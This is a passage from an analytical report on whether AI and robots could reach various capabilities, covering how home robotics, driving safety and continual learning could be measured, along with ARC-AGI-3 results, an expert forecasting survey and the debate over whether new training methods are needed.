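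No plumbing benchmark is in wide use, but one would be easy to build. Testers could install sinks with fittings from different countries and real faults, such as a blocked trap, a leaking joint or a split hose. Robots and professional plumbers would get the same tools and faults, and an inspector would check for leaks a week later. The results with light bulbs and computer cables suggest that robots would do badly on many of these jobs today.

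### Driving anywhere

Driving is much further along than housework. Robotaxis carry paying passengers, but Rivière and Denain found that they operate only in limited areas and sometimes with people monitoring them. The scenario requires cars with Level 5 autonomy that can also handle off-road terrain. Karger and colleagues define Level 5 as driving on any road in a region, in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage.

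Unusual events can reveal that driverless cars depend on people in ways passengers don't normally notice. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

A limited service area doesn't prove that a car can't drive elsewhere, because a company may lack permits or customers there. Testers could find out by running the cars on randomly chosen roads and tracks that the company has never mapped, and counting how often a safety driver has to take over.

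The claim of 99.9% greater safety is far harder to test. The US has about 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a car that was 99.9% safer would have one death per 80 billion miles. To show this with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 240 billion miles without a death, or roughly 7% of all the miles Americans drive in a year. Counting injuries, which are more common than deaths, would still take billions of miles.

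The target may be impossible to reach while human drivers share the roads. If one crash in 500 is unavoidable, for example because a drunk driver hits the car from behind at a red light, no car can be more than 99.8% safer.

Household chores and repairs to faults that testers introduce are *directly measurable*. If a robot never fails, testing it in about 300 randomly chosen homes would be enough for a first verdict, though no sample could confirm that it works in every home. The most dexterous factory work is *measurable by proxy*, because any list of tasks leaves some out. Driving on unfamiliar roads is *directly measurable*, but a thousandfold reduction in deaths is *observable only after the fact*.

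## Which of these capabilities would need a new kind of ability?

A robot that fails in an unfamiliar kitchen may only need more of the same training, or it may need a method that nobody has invented yet. If companies only need more data and computing power, past trends are a reasonable guide to when a capability will arrive, but nobody can use those trends to predict when someone will invent a new method.

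### Unmeasured, absent or out of reach

People who say that AI is missing an ability may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured it | A search of existing benchmarks finds no test of it | A valid test, whatever the score |
| Present systems can't do it | They fail a fair test even after skilled people have tried to make them succeed | One reliable success in a different set-up |
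| More training of the present kind wouldn't produce it | Successive models stay at the same level, and a known mechanism explains why | A later model succeeds after ordinary training |

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that benchmarks barely test several important functions, including lifelong learning, metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for an observation). It also argues that AI is weak at these functions because they are hard for a model to infer from records of what people write and do. A survey of benchmarks can support the claim about measurement, but it can't show that AI is weak, since nobody knows how a system would score on a test that doesn't exist. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that without clear measures, people both underestimate and overhype what AI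 can do.

Results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly AI can gain an ability it measurably lacked. The benchmark puts an AI into small video games without explaining the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need on their first try. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

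Some of the early failures came from the set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long conversations. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up. Zeng and colleagues made models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. With this method, Claude models scored 99% on the public games with no change to their weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it learned in training. The public games are probably easier than the hidden ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on them with the ordinary set-up. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in July that it couldn't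 work out unfamiliar rules.

A long run of scores near zero is also weak evidence that more training won't help. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models scored near zero and large ones did well, which suggested that abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that much of the jump came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per digit, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The model may have improved steadily even though its score hardly moved for years and then rose sharply.

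### What LEAP's panel expects AI to lack in 2030

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about seven cognitive limitations that LEAP panelists had proposed. The experts predicted what share of the panel would say in January 2031 that each limitation was still serious, which Murphy and colleagues define as continuing to constrain AI's economic value or real-world impact.

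| Limitation | What it means | Median forecast | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | Can't reliably judge and correct its own thinking, or keep gaining abilities after training | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment | Copes badly with the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalisation | Does badly on tasks unlike its training | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | Gives plausible but false information | 35% | 20–60% |
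| Shallow reasoning | Lacks real causal and logical reasoning outside maths and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration | Can't coordinate well with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | Can't keep and use information across sessions | 20% | 10–40% |

These figures are predicted shares of a vote. Panelists weren't asked whether fixing a limitation would take a new method, but they disagreed about this in their written explanations. Some thought that more computing power, parameters and data would improve reasoning, memory and robotics, while others wrote that "we need entirely new architectures". Many singled out metacognition and continual learning as the core unsolved problem. The panel was much less worried about memory, which suggests that it expected AI to become good at storing information before it became good at learning from it.

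The panel has tended to underestimate AI. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and AI did so in September 2026. Respondents with low forecasts often argued that language models couldn't do such creative mathematics. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos before the survey closed. Most of these surprises came in mathematics and coding, however, so they are weaker evidence about robots or learning on the job, where the panel expects AI to have the most trouble.

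### Learning that lasts

AI companies normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so the released model doesn't learn from its users, as *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains. A company can collect feedback and train a new version, but that version learns from the feedback in batches, months later. Updating the weights continuously is difficult because new training can overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers described in 1989 and called catastrophic interference.

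The usual workaround is external memory. An agent saves notes, past conversations or instructions in files and reads the relevant ones before its next task. To test how much this helps, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on a series of related problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

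$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best gain was 25.4%, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved by keeping its whole history in its context, the text a model can read at once. Systems built specially to manage memory did worse, and one gained 8.6% at twice the cost. Agents often kept relying on wrong early conclusions despite feedback. One task, for example, required them to drop what they had learned about a database's format when it changed halfway through.

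Stronger models weren't always better learners. Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer and generally more capable than Sonnet 4.6, gained 19.5% with the same method. This is only one comparison, and the margins of error overlap, so it isn't good evidence that present training doesn't supply the ability to learn from experience. The evidence would be good if the pattern held over several generations, with models improving at everything else.

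Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether AI agents learn from doing research. Five agents worked through series of machine-learning problems, most with a 30-minute limit. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with earlier experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Part of the early lead came from a faster start, since an agent scores zero until it submits something that works. Giving agents relevant insights from earlier problems changed how they began and searched but didn't consistently improve their final results. Experience made these agents faster but didn't make them better researchers, though scientists build up experience over a much longer time than a few half-hour problems.

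Longer office assignments are harder still. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job, such as maintaining a chip design. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed the whole series in 23.3% of tasks. The low completion rate doesn't show that the agent failed to learn, because its pass rate on the assignments it reached at each stage didn't decline steadily (86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%), even though later assignments are meant to be harder. The exam has no comparison with an agent whose memory is wiped, so it can't separate learning from general competence. Its AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of checklist items, but a submission must satisfy about 27 items to pass. If the grader's errors were random, it would fail more than half of perfect submissions.

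An agent's performance also depends on what it stores. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), there were 84 tasks that an agent never solved without memory. It solved 5 of them using stored experience and 22 using stored instructions. But with instructions, it kept solving only 65% of the tasks it had already solved, compared with 88% with experience.

Current systems can therefore learn from experience, but far less than the tasks allow. None of these four tests includes a GPT-6 model or allows a model's weights to change.

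### Learning from a few examples

A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while a large language model trains on trillions. This gap shows that models learn inefficiently during training, but a trained model can still pick up a new task quickly from its context. For example, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels.

The median person is a fairly easy comparison. ARC Prize originally compared AI with the second-best person on each level, then found that luck could decide who came second. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes at least one level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the best possible score. Even so, the result shows that present systems can work out a new game from a little experience. They lose what they learn when the context ends unless somebody saves it, so the remaining gap is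 again mostly one of lasting learning.

### Choosing problems and forming concepts

A research question can take years to prove its worth, so training that rewards good choices gets few signals, and gets them late. The *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning agents in five tiers, from those that follow fixed rules about what to remember to those that choose their own research problems and revise their priorities as findings come in. It places current products such as OpenAI's Codex in the bottom tier, with early signs of the second, where an agent decides what to learn from. The exam can't test for the top tier because it supplies every assignment.

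The two common workarounds are for people to choose the direction and let AI do the rest, or for AI to try thousands of questions and keep the successes, as OpenAI did with its 4,000 mathematics problems. The second works only where each attempt takes few resources and a failure is easy to recognise. The limited evidence on AI's own judgement suggests that it is improving gradually. For example, METR's ratings of the evaluations that models design have improved over the past year. This progress doesn't seem to have required a new method, but outsiders can't rule one out because companies rarely publish how they train their newest models.

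ARC-AGI-3 offers a small counterexample to another sceptical argument, that a model trained on human writing can only recombine human ideas. GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them, and Opus 5 rewrote puzzles as algebra and devised equations for reflections. Humans invented logic and algebra, and a notation for one game is far from a new branch of mathematics. But the models did build useful descriptions of environments they had never seen, which is part of forming a concept. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain much bigger ideas, but mathematicians will have to work through it to find out.

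### Improving where nobody can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to produce when a program can check the answer. If companies depend on such rewards, AI should improve fastest in fields where programs can check the answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked which best predicted the later data. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those for ordinary models.

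The three measures that show faster progress consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same acceleration. None of the four measures covers fiction or management, so they can't show whether AI is improving at those as quickly as at coding, or only slowly.

WeirdML also complicates the explanation. A program scores its tasks, so if easy checking were enough, progress there should have sped up too. Epoch AI suggests the cause may be that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. An acceleration could also have gone undetected, because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Steep gains on the Remote Labor Index, which is judged by people and isn't one of Epoch AI's measures, suggest that automatic checking isn't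 always necessary.

Companies have several substitutes for a proof checker. Experts can write detailed checklists, but a checklist covers only what its writer thought of. AI judges are cheap, but in the translation experiment they preferred the versions that readers liked less. Training a model to imitate an author requires no judge, and fine-tuning on the author's books was enough to produce short excerpts that trained readers liked.

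Imitation may bring AI to the level of the people it copies, but surpassing them seems to require another training signal. One LEAP respondent suggested that surpassing human experts could be "a qualitatively different" training problem from matching them. The rapid scenario often requires AI only to match the best people, for example by writing a prize-calibre novel or working as a highly competent chief executive, so imitation could take AI further towards those capabilities than towards superintelligence.

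### Is robotics short of data or of a way to learn?

People disagree about what robotics is missing and how to supply it. A roboticist on LEAP's panel called the field "severely data restricted". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the problem is algorithms. People need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. He concludes that the hardware is good enough and that a machine that learned as people do would largely solve robotics.

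Patel's example is convincing about hardware but not about data. A 20-year-old who learns to steer a robot arm in an afternoon has already spent over 100,000 waking hours moving their body and handling objects. Physical Intelligence's robots had under nine hours of data for most of their difficult tasks. A robot with similar earlier experience might learn just as quickly with today's algorithms, but nobody has collected enough data to find out.

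Recent results favour the view that present methods can go further. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose language model, doubled its predecessor's success rate with real robot arms in two months. For now, companies work around the problem by giving robots extra training for each job and letting people take over when a robot gets stuck. Both workarounds suit a factory much better than a stranger's kitchen.

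### The argument for a new method

Patel's argument is about far more than robots. With the steps he leaves implicit filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People become good at a job largely by learning on it, from a few examples and with little supervision.
2. AI models don't learn this way, so companies have to train each skill into them in advance, using specially made exercises and demonstrations.
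3. Jobs involve too many local and changing details for anyone to prepare all the exercises.
4. More training of this kind adds skills but not the ability to learn, so AI needs a new method to do whole jobs.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that continual learning is missing, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel regards the effort companies put into exercises as a sign that models lack the "critical core of learning". Mineault and colleagues suggest that more data of the usual kind might not help, because human behaviour doesn't reveal how people learn. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the researcher Andrew Lampinen also thinks people are still better at continual learning, though he argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems.

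People learn on the job, while released models keep their weights fixed. But a company can share what one copy of an AI learns with every other copy, which it can't do with its staff. If 10,000 copies each work for a day and save what they learned, the next version can train on more than 27 years of experience. That might make up for slow learning in a common job such as customer service, but it would help much less in a job that only one person in the world does.

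The last step, that more training can't teach a model to learn, is the weakest. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model trained on enough different problems gets better at working out new ones. Memory may improve with training too. Models already write summaries for themselves when their context fills up, and companies train them to do it well. The LessWrong post *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027, without any theoretical breakthrough. The same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on how much of its reasoning it could keep, which shows that better memory can greatly improve performance.

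Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The tests published in October and November don't seem to show one, although they covered only released models. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating a model's weights as it works may be closer than most people assume. On that view, Patel is right that AI needs something new, but researchers may already have most of it. Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030, so someone can believe an ability is missing and still forecast fast progress.

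The history of earlier gaps gives some support to both sides.

| Supposed gap | What happened | Did it take a new method? |
|---|---|---|
| Long chains of reasoning | Reasoning models improved greatly from 2024 | Yes, by the standards of 2023 |
| Visual puzzles of a new kind (ARC-AGI-2) | The winning contest score rose from 24% to 91% in a year | Partly; entrants adapted their systems to each puzzle |
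| Working out a game without its rules (ARC-AGI-3) | Scores went from under 1% to 100% within nine months | None is known, but better memory helped |
| Solving a Millennium Prize problem | AI did so in September and November 2026 | None is known |
| Lasting learning without notes | Released models still can't do it | Not yet known |
| Reliable housework in any home | Robots still can't do it | Not yet known |

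The contest scores and the 100%, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached with its reasoning preserved, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The answer depends largely on what counts as "the present kind" of training. A critic who argued in 2023 that predicting text would never produce reliable reasoning could fairly claim to have been right, because companies added large-scale reinforcement learning. A supporter of scaling could reply that the models still used the same kind of network and that the change took only a year or two. If the next gap closes in a similar way, both will probably say they were right again, but how long it takes matters more to a forecaster than who was right.

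### The scenario capabilities, one by one

The verdicts below are judgements about the third claim, whether the current kind of training would be enough. Reasonable people could differ by one step on several of them.

| Capability | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforming freelance programmers | More of the same | Programs can check much of the work, and notes can hold what an AI learns about a client's code |
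| Customer-service, paralegal and administrative work | More of the same | Tasks repeat, and most of the remaining problems concern reliability |
| Doing years of checkable research in days | More of the same | AI has already done it for known proofs |
| Tailor-made cures and new materials | Undecided | AI designs well but has not shown that it can choose the right questions |
| AI research that keeps accelerating | Undecided | It depends on research judgement |
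| A prize-calibre novel | Undecided | Style responds to training, but nobody has tested originality over a whole book |
| Negotiating book and film contracts | More of the same | Many examples exist, and simulated negotiations can supply practice |
| Running a publisher or a film studio | Probably something new | Lessons are few, late and specific to one company |
| The most dexterous factory work | More of the same | Companies can train a robot for each job |
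| Chores and plumbing in any home | Undecided | It is unclear whether robots lack data or a better way to learn |
| Driving wherever a person can | More of the same | Cars already drive well in limited areas, and companies can collect data elsewhere |

Running a company is the strongest case for a new ability because it involves several of the weaknesses at once. A studio head makes perhaps a dozen major decisions a year, learns the results years later, and has to work out which old lessons still apply. Current agents are poor at dropping outdated beliefs, and no program can quickly check whether a decision was right. But human executives get just as little feedback and rely heavily on general knowledge, which AI has plenty of. If an AI with good notes ran a chain of shops for two years and kept getting better at it, this verdict should change to "undecided".

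For AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 30% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher needs new methods is a reasonable starting point. METR's evidence that judgement is improving should lower that estimate a little. Needing a new method would delay this capability less than the others, because automated coders would already be helping to look for it.

Whether writing a prize-calibre novel needs a new kind of ability depends on what judges want. If they want a book as good as recent shortlisted ones, a model could learn a great deal from those books and from readers' reactions to its drafts. If they want a kind of book that nobody has written before, present training rewards nearly the opposite, since a model learns to predict what people have already written.

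Household robots may provide the earliest answer. Several companies are collecting far more data on movement than anyone had a year ago. If their robots' success rate in unfamiliar homes keeps rising with more data, then the robots mainly lacked data. If it levels off well below 99% while factory robots keep improving, Patel's explanation will look much stronger.
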